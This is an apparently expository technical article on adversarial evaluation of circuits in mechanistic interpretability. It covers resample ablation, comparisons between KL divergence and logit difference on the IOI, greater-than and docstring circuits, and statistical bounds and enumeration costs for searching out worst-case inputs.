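# Adversarial search for inputs where a circuit and its full model disagree

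## Circuits, ablation and the three test tasks

Adversarial circuit evaluation is a method for testing explanations of neural networks in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms a trained network has learned. Researchers in this field often explain a behavior by naming a circuit, a small subset of the network's components and connections that they claim carries out one task. They usually check the claim by comparing the circuit with the full model over many examples and reporting an average. An adversarial evaluation looks for the examples on which the two disagree most. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran such a search on three circuits from the earlier literature. They argued that a circuit meant to support guarantees about a model has to match the model on every input, including rare ones.

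### The model as a graph

A language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, that reflects how likely it is to come next. The three circuits come from transformers, the standard design for such models. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector, and two kinds of component, arranged in layers, then add to that vector. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at a single position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total at each position the residual stream. Each component computes its output from the residual stream and adds it back in, and the final total determines the logits.

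Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split it into its parts. The input to the MLP in the tenth layer, for example, is the token's own vector plus one contribution from each earlier head and MLP. This yields a graph whose nodes are the heads, the MLPs, the input and the output, with an edge from every node to every later one. A head has three inputs. The query and the key set how much weight it gives to each position, and the value supplies what it copies from there. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted the edges into each of these inputs separately. By that count, GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads and one MLP in each of its 12 layers, has 32,923 edges. A circuit is a set of these edges, and the largest of the three circuits has 1,041.

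### Running the circuit alone

A circuit cannot run by itself because its components were trained to receive input from the whole network. Researchers therefore keep the full network and use ablation, which overwrites every contribution that travels along edges outside the circuit. In resample ablation, the replacement values come from running the network on another input, called the patch input. For example, the clean input might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the patch input "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

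1. Run the full model on the clean input and keep its prediction.
2. Run the full model on the patch input and store the output of every component at every position.
3. Run the model on the clean input again, but assemble each component's input edge by edge. On an edge inside the circuit, use what the source component computes in the present run. On an edge outside it, use the stored value from the patch input.
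4. Compare the resulting prediction with the one from the first step.

In the third step, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso describe it, the program subtracts the source's current contribution from the target's input and adds the stored one. The same head can thus send a clean value to one later component and a patched value to another. The names Mary and John can reach the output only along the circuit's edges, so if the prediction is still "Mary", those edges were enough for this pair of inputs. Because the circuit's output can depend on the patch input as well as the clean one, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso write it as C(x, x̃), where x is the clean input and x̃ is the patch input. They write the full model's output as M(x).

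Zero ablation and mean ablation are also common. Zero ablation replaces each outside value with zero. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found its results noisy and noted that zero is an arbitrary choice, because later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones as a fixed offset. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces each value with its average over a reference set of prompts. Averaging over sentences with random names erases which names occurred but keeps whatever all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Resample ablation also keeps what the clean and patch inputs have in common, and its replacement values occurred together in a real run. However, ordinary text may never produce the resulting mixture of clean and patched values.

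The choice of ablation affects which edges count as necessary. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed this on a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its edges carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling that edge changes nothing, so a circuit can leave it out, but zeroing it removes the positions, so the circuit must include it. They concluded that the ablation is part of the task, and that a set of prompts alone does not define a correct circuit.

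Resample ablation also requires choosing a patch input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss this choice for sentences like the one about Mary and John. A patch input that keeps both names but swaps their roles exposes the components that track who gives and who receives. Components that only register which names are present receive the same information in both runs, so ablating them has little effect even if the model relies on them. To confirm a whole circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the proposed mechanism should handle.

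### Measuring the gap

The most general measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two complete probability distributions. If the model gives a token probability p and the circuit gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 0.7 and "John" 0.1, the circuit gives "Mary" 0.5 and "John" 0.3, and both spread the remaining 0.2 over other tokens in the same way. The divergence is then 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.13. If the circuit instead gives "Mary" 0.01 and "John" 0.79, it rises to about 2.8. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Because the formula weights each token by the model's probability, the largest values occur when the circuit gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the model.

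Logit difference is a narrower measure. It is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. A model converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them, so a difference of d means that the right answer is e^d times as probable as the wrong one. In the first example, the model favors "Mary" over "John" by 7 to 1, a logit difference of 1.95. The circuit favors "Mary" by 5 to 3, a logit difference of 0.51, which is about 26% of the model's. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives GPT-2 small's average logit difference on sentences of this kind as about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1.

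Logit difference and KL divergence can disagree sharply. A circuit could move most of the probability to "them" and leave "Mary" 0.07 and "John" 0.01. The ratio would still be 7 to 1, so the logit difference would match the model's perfectly, while the KL divergence would be at least 1.5. Conmy and colleagues raised another problem with logit difference, which is that a circuit's value can be larger or smaller than the model's, whereas KL divergence is never negative. They judged KL divergence the least flawed of the measures they tried.

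Faithfulness, the usual measure of how well a circuit reproduces the full model, is an average over a dataset of prompts for the task. Conmy and colleagues computed the KL divergence between the circuit's and the full model's outputs on each prompt, then averaged it over the prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference separately for the full model and the circuit, then reported the distance between the two averages. Under the second method, a prompt on which the circuit's logit difference is 2 above the full model's cancels one on which it is 2 below.

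### The three tasks

In indirect object identification (IOI), the task in the sentence about Mary and John, the model should name the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. They traced the behavior of GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads and proposed a three-step mechanism. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the weight that the name mover heads give to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Other heads help detect the repeated name, make the right answer less likely, or take over when researchers disable the name movers.

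Across 100,000 prompts, the full model had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Under mean ablation, the circuit's average was 0.46 lower, so it kept 87% of the difference. The circuit did less well on a harder test, in which Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. Removing heads chosen at random or by type produced only small gaps between the two, but removing sets built by a greedy search, one head at a time, produced gaps of up to 3.09. This was already a worst-case search, but over components rather than inputs.

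Researchers still use IOI, although GPT-2 small is no longer an interesting model in its own right. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) call IOI a canonical task in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small is 79.7% accurate on the task. That is well below 99.3%, presumably because the lower figure requires the correct name to score higher than every other token, not just the other name.

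The greater-than task, also on GPT-2 small, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit continuation above 32 makes sense. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found that attention heads in the middle layers bring the start year to the end of the prompt, and the MLPs in the last four layers then raise the probability of later years. They scored the behavior by probability difference, the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. For the patch input, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, which makes nearly every continuation valid. The full model scored 81.7% and the circuit 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's score. When they gave the patched values to the circuit instead, the score dropped to −36.6%, which is good evidence that the model needs these components.

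For the docstring task, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, turned to a much smaller model with no MLPs at all, trained on English text and Python code. A docstring is a description, inside a function, of what the function does and what arguments it takes. The model has to name the next argument in prompts of this form, filled with random words:

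```
def load(self, path, mode, width, depth, color, limit):
    """river button morning

    :param width: garden letter
    :param depth: copper window
    :param
```

The answer is "color", because it follows "depth" in the first line. The extra arguments around it prevent the model from finding the answer by counting lines. In the proposed mechanism, two heads mark the position of each argument in the definition with the name of the argument before it, so the position of "color" carries a trace of "depth". One of these heads also copies "depth" from the previous docstring line to the end of the prompt. In the last layer, two argument mover heads match the "depth" at the end of the prompt with the trace at "color", which lets them find "color" and copy it.

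Heimersheim and Janiak reported that their circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance. The full model chose the right argument in 56% of cases, and the right argument's logit exceeded that of the best-scoring wrong argument by an average of only 0.5. Resampling every head outside the circuit reduced accuracy to 42%, compared with 17% for chance.

These original scores use different ablations and measures, so they are weak evidence of which circuit is best. Conmy and colleagues rebuilt all three circuits as sets of edges and tested them with resample ablation. Their samples were small (50 IOI prompts from a single template, for instance), which is one reason the full model's scores differ from the original ones.

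| Task | Edges in the circuit | Average KL divergence | Task score, full model | Task score, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 of 32,923 | 0.44 | 4.11 (logit difference) | 3.24 |
| Greater-than | 262 of 32,923 | 0.078 | 84% (probability difference) | 72% |
| Docstring | 37 of 1,377 | 1.1 | 0.48 (logit difference) | −1.6 |

The docstring circuit looks weak even on average, because its negative score means that some wrong argument typically scored higher than the right one. The researchers who found it had suggested these connections but lacked the software to test them edge by edge. The averages for the other two circuits gave little reason for concern.

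### What an average can hide

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on 1,000 prompts. The KL divergence is 0.05 on 990 of them, which is close to perfect, and 8 on the other 10, where the circuit gives almost no probability to the model's answer. The average is 0.13. A second circuit that is slightly off on every prompt, as in the first example with Mary and John, gets the same average.

Logit difference hides the failures even more thoroughly. Suppose the full model averages 3.56, while the circuit scores 3.6 on the 990 good prompts and −5 on the 10 bad ones, where it strongly prefers the wrong name. The circuit then averages 3.51, or 99% of the model's average. The failures may also follow a pattern. If the 10 bad prompts are the only ones in the dataset that mention a necklace, the circuit fails on every necklace prompt and is missing some part of the model that matters for them.

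There was evidence of such unevenness in the IOI circuit before anyone searched for its worst inputs. Miller and colleagues computed the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovered on each prompt, and found that the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference, the denominator, is close to zero. They concluded that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and urged researchers to report the worst case as well. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did so for all three circuits and found that two of them, IOI and docstring, failed severely on ordinary-looking prompts.

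## Choosing the inputs to search and the measure of disagreement

An adversarial search replaces the average over prompts with a maximum. Let X be the domain, and let P(x) be the set of patch inputs that the search may combine with the clean input x. The search looks for

max D(M(x) ‖ C(x, x̃)), over all x in X and all x̃ in P(x),

where D is a measure of disagreement, such as KL divergence. The result is the worst gap, together with the pair of inputs that produced it. The pair is often more useful than the number, because a researcher can read it and look for the cause. Zero and mean ablation need no patch input, so under them the search runs over x alone.

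Enlarging X or P(x) can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the worst gaps of two circuits are comparable only if both searches used the same inputs and measure. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) treats the domain, the tokens being compared and the ablation as parts of the claim about a circuit. One circuit in the paper, which closes quotation marks, passes every test on a declared domain of 1,280 prompts. Somani also reports a counterexample from outside that domain, which limits how far the claim extends but does not refute it.

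The test also has to run the circuit that the claim describes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of running a circuit in the Pythia language models. Keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### The domain

The narrowest common domain is a template grid, which contains every sentence that a template can produce from fixed lists of words. The IOI prompts that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched use only eight objects, including a ring, a computer and a snack. Each sentence in the grid is a plain instance of the task, so a failure on one counts directly against the claim that the circuit performs the task. If the circuit passes, the result covers only the listed words, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso thought it plausible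 that the IOI circuit would do very poorly on other objects.

Reworded prompts test whether the claim extends beyond the format in which researchers found the circuit. The mechanism that Wang and colleagues proposed suppresses whichever name occurs twice, so it should favor neither name when both occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by inserting "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. GPT-2 small's average logit difference was still 2.1, or odds of about 8 to 1 for "Mary", and the circuit favored "Mary" even more strongly. These results don't contradict the claim about the original sentences, but they show that the three-step description poorly predicts what the circuit computes elsewhere, and that the circuit poorly matches the model on the new sentences.

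A search over arbitrary token strings can use any input the model accepts. The IOI circuit is unlikely to match GPT-2 small on French poetry or a list of prices, since it leaves out most of what the model uses for such text. A large gap there is not evidence against a claim about indirect objects, but it matters if someone relies on the circuit wherever the model runs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of editing a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training. The model in training may produce outputs on which the edit fails, and those outputs need not follow a template.

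For image classifiers and other networks with numerical inputs, the search domain can be a continuous region, such as every input within a small distance of a given one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses such regions, which a verifier can check completely. A disagreement in the region shows that the circuit's agreement with the model is fragile near the given input. In a language model, the region would surround the vectors that represent the tokens. Most points in it correspond to no text, so a disagreement found there may not occur for any text a user could type.

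### The patch input

The simplest pairing rule uses the same patch input for every clean input. This makes the results easy to compare, but any peculiarity of that patch input affects them all. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso began with this rule and later used two others that let the patch input vary.

Matched pairs follow the original datasets. For IOI, the patch sentence keeps the place and the object but has three different names. For greater-than, it keeps the event and the century, and the start year ends in 01. For docstring, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso say that only the argument names in the docstring differ, but their printed examples also replace the three middle arguments of the function definition. Mixed pairs drop these restrictions, so the replacement values for a sentence about a basketball in a house can come from a sentence about a drink in a garden. The set of mixed pairs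 includes all the matched ones, so its true maximum gap is at least as high. In uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, the average gap was also higher for all three circuits.

They argue for mixed pairs on the grounds that no step of the proposed IOI mechanism depends on the place or the object. If the account is complete, changing the place and object outside the circuit should make no difference. The patch sentences also use the same template, so they are not unusual inputs.

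Mixed pairs can also expose more of the model because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. If a head outside the circuit responds to the word "necklace", and both prompts in a matched pair contain that word, the head sends the same signal in both runs and the test doesn't detect it.

However, nobody claimed the circuits would hold under mixed pairs. Earlier resample-ablation tests kept the place and object constant, so researchers had no reason to include the edges that carry them. If the ablation is part of the task, as Miller and colleagues argued, then the task with matched pairs is to find the right name given the place and object, and using mixed pairs makes that task larger.

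*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises a related objection to adversaries that can choose freely what to ablate. In some theoretical models, a network holds more circuits than it has neurons. Only some are active on a given input, and the inactive ones add positive or negative noise. An unrestricted adversary could ablate only the inactive circuits that add negative noise. The remaining positive noise would add up and change the output even if the explanation under test were correct. A choice tuned to one input should do little harm on others, so the paper considers adversaries whose choice has to work across many inputs.

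A search over mixed pairs allows much less freedom, because all the replacement values come from a single real run. The same remedy is still available, which is to look for one patch input that raises the average gap over many clean inputs.

I would weigh the two kinds of failure differently.

A failure on a matched pair contradicts the claim that the circuit's discoverers tested. If the circuit fails only on mixed pairs, this contradicts the broader claim that nothing outside the circuit responds to the place or object in a way that affects the model's output.

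### The measure

KL divergence can be computed without specifying a correct answer, and it measures any change in the distribution over the vocabulary, including changes unrelated to the task. The alternatives capture fewer of these changes.

Top-token disagreement counts an input as a failure if the circuit and the model have different most likely tokens. This is the difference a user would notice if the model always output its most likely token. However, the result is only yes or no, so a search can't use it to tell whether one input is closer to a failure than another.

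A narrower version compares only which of a few candidate tokens the circuit and the full model choose. Somani considers only whether the next token is a single or a double quotation mark, which keeps the property simple enough to prove. This kind of measure misses any change involving tokens outside the candidate set, such as a shift from "Mary" to "them".

The measure should also compare the circuit's choice with the model's choice, not with the right answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) separated IOI prompts that GPT-2 small gets right from those it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the original circuit chose the same one of the two names as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit's average logit difference barely revealed this failure, since it was 95.6% of the way from an empty circuit's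 to the full model's. Overall agreement would barely reveal it either. In one of the paper's test sets, the model erred on 225 of 26,000 prompts, and at that rate the circuit and the model would still agree almost 99% of the time.

Errors often have narrow margins, so a small change can flip the answer, but Zhang and colleagues still found the difference between the groups when they compared prompts with equally narrow margins. A search that scored the circuit on finding the right name would count it as successful when it corrected the model's mistakes.

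The ratio of logit differences divides the circuit's logit difference by the model's, so 100% is a perfect match. Miller and colleagues found that computing the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher figures for the IOI circuit than dividing one average by the other. A search over single inputs has to use the per-prompt ratio, which becomes very large when the model's logit difference is close to zero. Maximizing the ratio's distance from 100% would therefore lead the search to prompts where the model gives both answers nearly equal logits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* avoids the division by limiting the absolute difference between the circuit's and the model's logits.

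Two invented prompts show how far the measures can diverge. On prompt A, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.45 and "John" 0.44, while the circuit gives them 0.44 and 0.45. On prompt B, the model gives "Mary" 0.90 and "John" 0.02, while the circuit gives them 0.30 and 0.10. On each prompt, the model and the circuit spread the remaining probability thinly over other tokens, in the same proportions.

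| Measure | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.0002 | 0.80 |
| Top token | different | same |
| Choice between the two names | different | same |
| Ratio of logit differences | −100% | 29% |

KL divergence ranks B as far worse, while the other three measures rank A as worse. On A, the circuit's output barely differs from the model's, but the difference reverses a near tie. On B, the circuit loses two thirds of the model's confidence but gives the same answer.

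The greater-than results of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso contain a similar contrast. On "The sanctions lasted from the year 1520 to 15", with a matched patch input, the KL divergence is only 0.60, but the model's top token is "30" and the circuit's is "21". Both answers are valid, so checking only for validity would not reveal the disagreement. On a mixed pair with the start year 1694, the reported divergence is 5.31, yet "95" is the top token for both the model and the circuit. The 5.31 figure may be unreliable, because a divergence that large would normally leave "95" with well under 1% of the circuit's probability. That is hard to reconcile with the listed logits, which make "95" about four times as probable as any other token.

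The choice of measure also affects other patching experiments. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes tests of where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The MLPs at the last token of the subject appeared much more important when effects were measured by probability than by logit difference.

### The direction of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two outputs matters. Suppose the model (M) splits its probability evenly between "Mary" and "John", while the circuit (C) gives "Mary" 0.999 and "John" 0.001. Then D(M ‖ C) is 2.76 and D(C ‖ M) is 0.69. These two values would be swapped if the model and the circuit had each other's outputs.

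Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso put the model first in the KL divergence. This order penalizes a circuit heavily for ruling out a likely token but only lightly for adding wrong answers to the right ones. For example, if a circuit puts half its probability on a name the model excludes and the other half follows the model's distribution, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. A researcher who worries about such additions can put the circuit first or search in both directions.

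### Why passing does not single out a circuit

The full model passes every such search with a gap of zero, and several smaller circuits may pass too. The blog series "Which Circuit is it?" explores this problem in a network small enough to check every possible subcircuit. The network has two hidden layers of two neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several subcircuits gave the right output on all four possible inputs. Many of them did not contain one another, so they differed by more than added components.

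The researchers then widened the domain by adding random noise to the inputs and by scaling inputs far outside the normal range, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10). Neither test clearly separated the two leading candidates, numbers 34 and 44. Under noise, 44 seemed to follow the network's logit more closely on the input (0, 0), but 34 agreed with the network more often on the final 0 or 1. The researchers had trained this network on noisy inputs. When they trained another almost without noise, the tests separated the candidates more, but inconsistently, since 44 withstood noise better than 47 but did worse out of range.

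*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post in the series, swaps activations between runs on different inputs, both inside and outside each subcircuit. In these tests, 34 did best, mainly because of the results for the rest of the network. But 34 refers only to a set of neurons, and the best choices of connections among them all scored the same.

Larger models show a similar pattern. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency. Yet edges that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped on the others. In every model but the smallest, the edges common to most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.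 These comparisons mostly use average accuracy, so a worst-case search might still find inputs where some of the circuits disagree.

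## Sampling and enumerating inputs, and what a sample proves about the tail

Once a researcher has fixed the domain, the pairing rule and the measure, the simplest search is to run the circuit on many random inputs and look at those with the largest gaps from the full model. If the domain is small enough, the researcher can run every input instead. A random sample gives a statistical upper bound on how common large gaps are, while running every input finds the largest gap in the domain.

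### The sampling procedure

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew inputs from each task's template grid, giving every word in a list the same chance. Their main search used mixed pairs:

1. Draw 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 patch inputs.
2. Combine every clean input with every patch input, which gives a million pairs, and compute the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs on each pair.
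3. Report the maximum and several high percentiles, up to the 99.99th. The 99th percentile, for example, is the value that only 1% of the gaps exceed.
4. List the ten pairs with the largest gaps, together with the three most likely tokens according to the model and according to the circuit.
5. Group the gaps by the words that fill the template, such as the object and the place, and compare the maximum and the high percentiles across groups.

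Matched pairs can't be crossed this way because each patch input has to fit its clean input, so the researchers drew a million matched pairs directly.

The fifth step needs care because each group contains few distinct sentences. With eight objects and eight places, 1,000 clean IOI sentences leave about 16 for each combination. Pairing each sentence with 1,000 patch inputs gives about 16,000 pairs per combination, but the 99.99th percentile is still one of the two highest gaps. A single pair of names that produces unusually large gaps can therefore make a combination look bad. A researcher who finds such a pattern should draw a fresh sample from the suspicious group before trusting the pattern.

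### A bound on the percentiles

The 95th percentile of a sample can easily be lower than the true 95th percentile, which makes the circuit look better than it is. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso guard against this by taking a slightly higher value from the sample. Let p be the percentile written as a fraction, x_p its true value, and ε a safety margin with p + ε < 1. Sort n independent gaps from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. If x̂_p is that gap, then

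Pr(x̂_p ≥ x_p) = F_Binom(k − 1; n, p).

The right-hand side is the probability of at most k − 1 successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p.

The formula follows from counting the gaps that lie below x_p. The k-th smallest gap lies below x_p only if at least k of the n gaps do, so the estimate x̂_p is high enough exactly when k − 1 or fewer do. Each gap has probability p of lying below x_p, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. The textbook method in *Confidence interval for a median and other quantiles* starts from the same distribution. The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution of gaps. On a finite set of prompts, several inputs may have the same gap, and the chance of lying strictly below x_p can then be less than p. If it is, the formula gives a minimum for the confidence instead of its exact value.

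If p = 0.95, ε = 0.04 and n = 59, then (p + ε)n is 58.41, which rounds up to 59, so x̂_p is the largest gap in the sample. It is below the true 95th percentile only if all 59 gaps are, which has probability 0.95^59, or 0.048. The bound therefore holds with probability 0.952, so after 59 independent draws a researcher can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the pairs have a larger gap than the largest one drawn. With 58 draws the confidence would be 94.9%.

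Two simpler formulas show how quickly the confidence grows with n. The Chernoff bound is

Pr(x̂_p ≥ x_p) ≥ 1 − exp(−nD), where D = (p + ε) ln((p + ε)/p) + (1 − p − ε) ln((1 − p − ε)/(1 − p)).

Here D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability p + ε and one with probability p. Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr(x̂_p ≥ x_p) ≥ 1 − exp(−2nε²).

In the example with 59 draws, Chernoff guarantees only 77% and Hoeffding 17%. Hoeffding's bound is this weak because it ignores p, and the number of gaps below a percentile varies much less when p is close to 1 than when it is close to one half. The paper's appendix states Hoeffding's inequality without the factor of 2, which is true but weaker (it would guarantee 9% here). The paper's sample sizes use the version with the 2.

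The table gives those sample sizes. Its last column, which follows from the formula for k, shows which gap to report when using the exact sample size.

| Percentile | ε | Confidence | Draws, exact | Draws, Chernoff | Draws, Hoeffding | Gap to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.04 | 95% | 59 | 122 | 937 | largest |
| 95th | 0.01 | 95% | 1,282 | 2,659 | 14,979 | 52nd largest |
| 95th | 0.01 | 99% | 2,437 | 4,088 | 23,026 | 98th largest |
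| 99th | 0.005 | 95% | 1,049 | 1,937 | 59,915 | 6th largest |
| 99th | 0.005 | 99% | 1,736 | 2,978 | 92,104 | 9th largest |
| 99.9th | 0.0005 | 99.9% | 31,236 | 44,987 | 13,815,511 | 16th largest |

The first two rows contain the same kind of claim with the same confidence, but the second needs over 20 times as many draws. With the extra draws, the reported value is less pessimistic because it estimates roughly the 96th percentile instead of the 99th.

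All of these are upper limits, which help show that a circuit is good, but showing that it is bad requires a lower limit. *Confidence and Assurance of Percentiles* (2024) gives a two-sided version, in which the probability that x_p lies between the i-th and the j-th smallest values is the binomial probability of i to j − 1 successes. With 1,000 independent gaps, the true 95th percentile lies between the 936th and the 964th smallest with about 96% confidence.

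### Why a million crossed pairs are not a million draws

The bound assumes independent draws, but the million mixed pairs are not independent, because each clean input and each patch input appears in 1,000 of them. Suppose one clean input in 1,000 has a feature that makes the circuit fail. A million independent pairs would include about 1,000 with that feature. Pairing each of 1,000 clean inputs with each of 1,000 patch inputs gives either none or at least 1,000, and the chance of none is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. The dependence is also visible in the ten worst pairs for IOI, five of which use the same patch sentence, about Samuel, Adam and Daniel.

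Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore count the million pairs as only 1,000 draws. This leaves a confidence of 91.9% for the 95th percentile with ε = 0.01, and 93.4% for the 99th with ε = 0.005. They consider these figures underestimates, which is plausible, but they don't prove it. The figures hold for 1,000 pairs that share no inputs, such as those formed by matching each clean input with the patch input at the same position. For the full million, the Chernoff bound with n = 1,000 still applies, because the crossed sample averages over all the ways of forming such pairs, and averaging can't weaken that bound. It guarantees a confidence of 68% for the 95th percentile and 79% for the 99th.

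The sample provides much less evidence about the higher percentiles. The largest of 1,000 independent gaps has a 63% chance of exceeding the true 99.9th percentile, but under a 10% chance of exceeding the true 99.99th. I would read the 99.99th percentile of a crossed sample as describing the pairs in that sample, not as a limit on the rest of the domain.

A million independent pairs would do far better. According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, ε = 0.0005 then gives 98.9% confidence for the 95th percentile and near certainty for the 99th, 99.9th and 99.99th. The claim for the 99.99th can't be right as stated, because 0.9999 + 0.0005 is more than 1 and the bound would be the 1,000,400th smallest of a million gaps. Setting ε = 0.00005 fixes this and still gives more than 99.99% confidence.

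Crossing saves at most about two thirds of the runs, because the full model has to run only once on each of the 2,000 inputs but the circuit has to run a million times under either design. Crossing also makes it easy to see whether failures depend on the clean input or the patch input.

### Failures too rare to sample

The bound covers percentiles but never the maximum, however large the sample. If a failure has probability q on each draw, n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. It takes about 3/q draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

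| Probability of the failure | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

A million independent draws would reveal a one-in-a-million failure only 63% of the time. If n draws produce no failure, the researcher can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This bounds how often the circuit fails but not how badly, because the draws give no information about the size of a gap they missed.

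The largest gap in a sample is a guaranteed lower bound on the true maximum, even if the draws are dependent or prompts repeat. One pair with a large gap is enough to refute the claim that the gap is always small.

These confidence levels also require that nobody used the sampled prompts to choose the circuit. One of Somani's circuits, which is meant to pick the matching closing bracket, was correct on all 256 prompts used to select it. On 256 new prompts it was correct on 247, an error rate of 3.5%. If the first 256 had been an independent test, they would have given 95% confidence that the error rate was below 1.2%.

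Importance sampling can reach rarer events. The researcher draws inputs from a distribution q(x) under which failures are more common than under the distribution of interest, p(x), and gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x). Suppose a failure has probability one in a million under p and one in 100 under q. A few hundred draws from q are then enough to see it. Each time it appears, it gets a weight of 1/10,000, so the average over many draws comes out at one in a million, its probability under p.

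The difficulty is finding a good q. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tests two methods that start from p and shift it toward inputs likely to produce the event. One chooses each token independently, while the other lets the choices depend on one another. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies events with probabilities from one in a billion to one in 100,000. In both papers the event is that the model ranks a particular token first, but the same weighting would also estimate how often the gap exceeds some tolerance. That estimate would not bound the maximum gap either, because if q never reaches some kind of failure, the samples won't show that it was missed.

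### Running every input

A finite domain removes the uncertainty if it is small enough to run in full. Whether it is depends mostly on the patch inputs.

The greater-than prompts of Hanna and colleagues combine 120 nouns, seven centuries (the 1100s to the 1700s) and start years ending in 02 to 98. That makes at most 120 × 7 × 97 = 81,480 prompts, and slightly fewer after removing years that GPT-2 reads as a single token. Each prompt has one matched patch input (the version ending in 01), so there are as many matched pairs as prompts. Mixed pairs can combine any of the 120 × 7 = 840 patch prompts with any clean prompt, which gives about 68 million pairs.

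IOI has more possible inputs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) lists 87 names, eight places and eight objects. There are 87 × 86 ways to choose the giver and the receiver, so one template produces 87 × 86 × 8 × 8 = 478,848 clean sentences. Each clean sentence can be paired with 87 × 86 × 85 = 635,970 patch sentences that use three distinct names, even if the place and the object stay the same. The prompts of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso include a few other names, such as Sean, so their grid is somewhat larger.

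The times below assume 1,000 circuit runs per second, a round figure chosen for comparison.

| Domain | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, matched pairs | 81,480 | 1.4 minutes |
| Greater-than, mixed pairs | 68 million | 19 hours |
| IOI, one template, a single patch input | 478,848 | 8 minutes |
| IOI, one template, matched pairs | 305 billion | about 10 years |
| IOI, one template, mixed pairs | 19 trillion | about 600 years |

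For IOI, zero and mean ablation take as much compute as the third row. Under resample ablation, a researcher could run all the clean sentences against ten randomly chosen patch inputs in less than an hour and a half. This would find the true maximum for those ten. Sampling the clean sentences as well would be less efficient than running them all, because a researcher needs about 1.4 million random draws to have a 95% chance of hitting one particular sentence among 478,848, three times as many as a complete run.

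Larger word lists make enumeration impractical. The IOI data in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, come from 43 templates, 166 names, 319 objects and 247 places. If every template used all the lists, there would be about 93 billion clean sentences, not counting patch inputs. The benchmark draws 10,000 for each of its training and validation sets.

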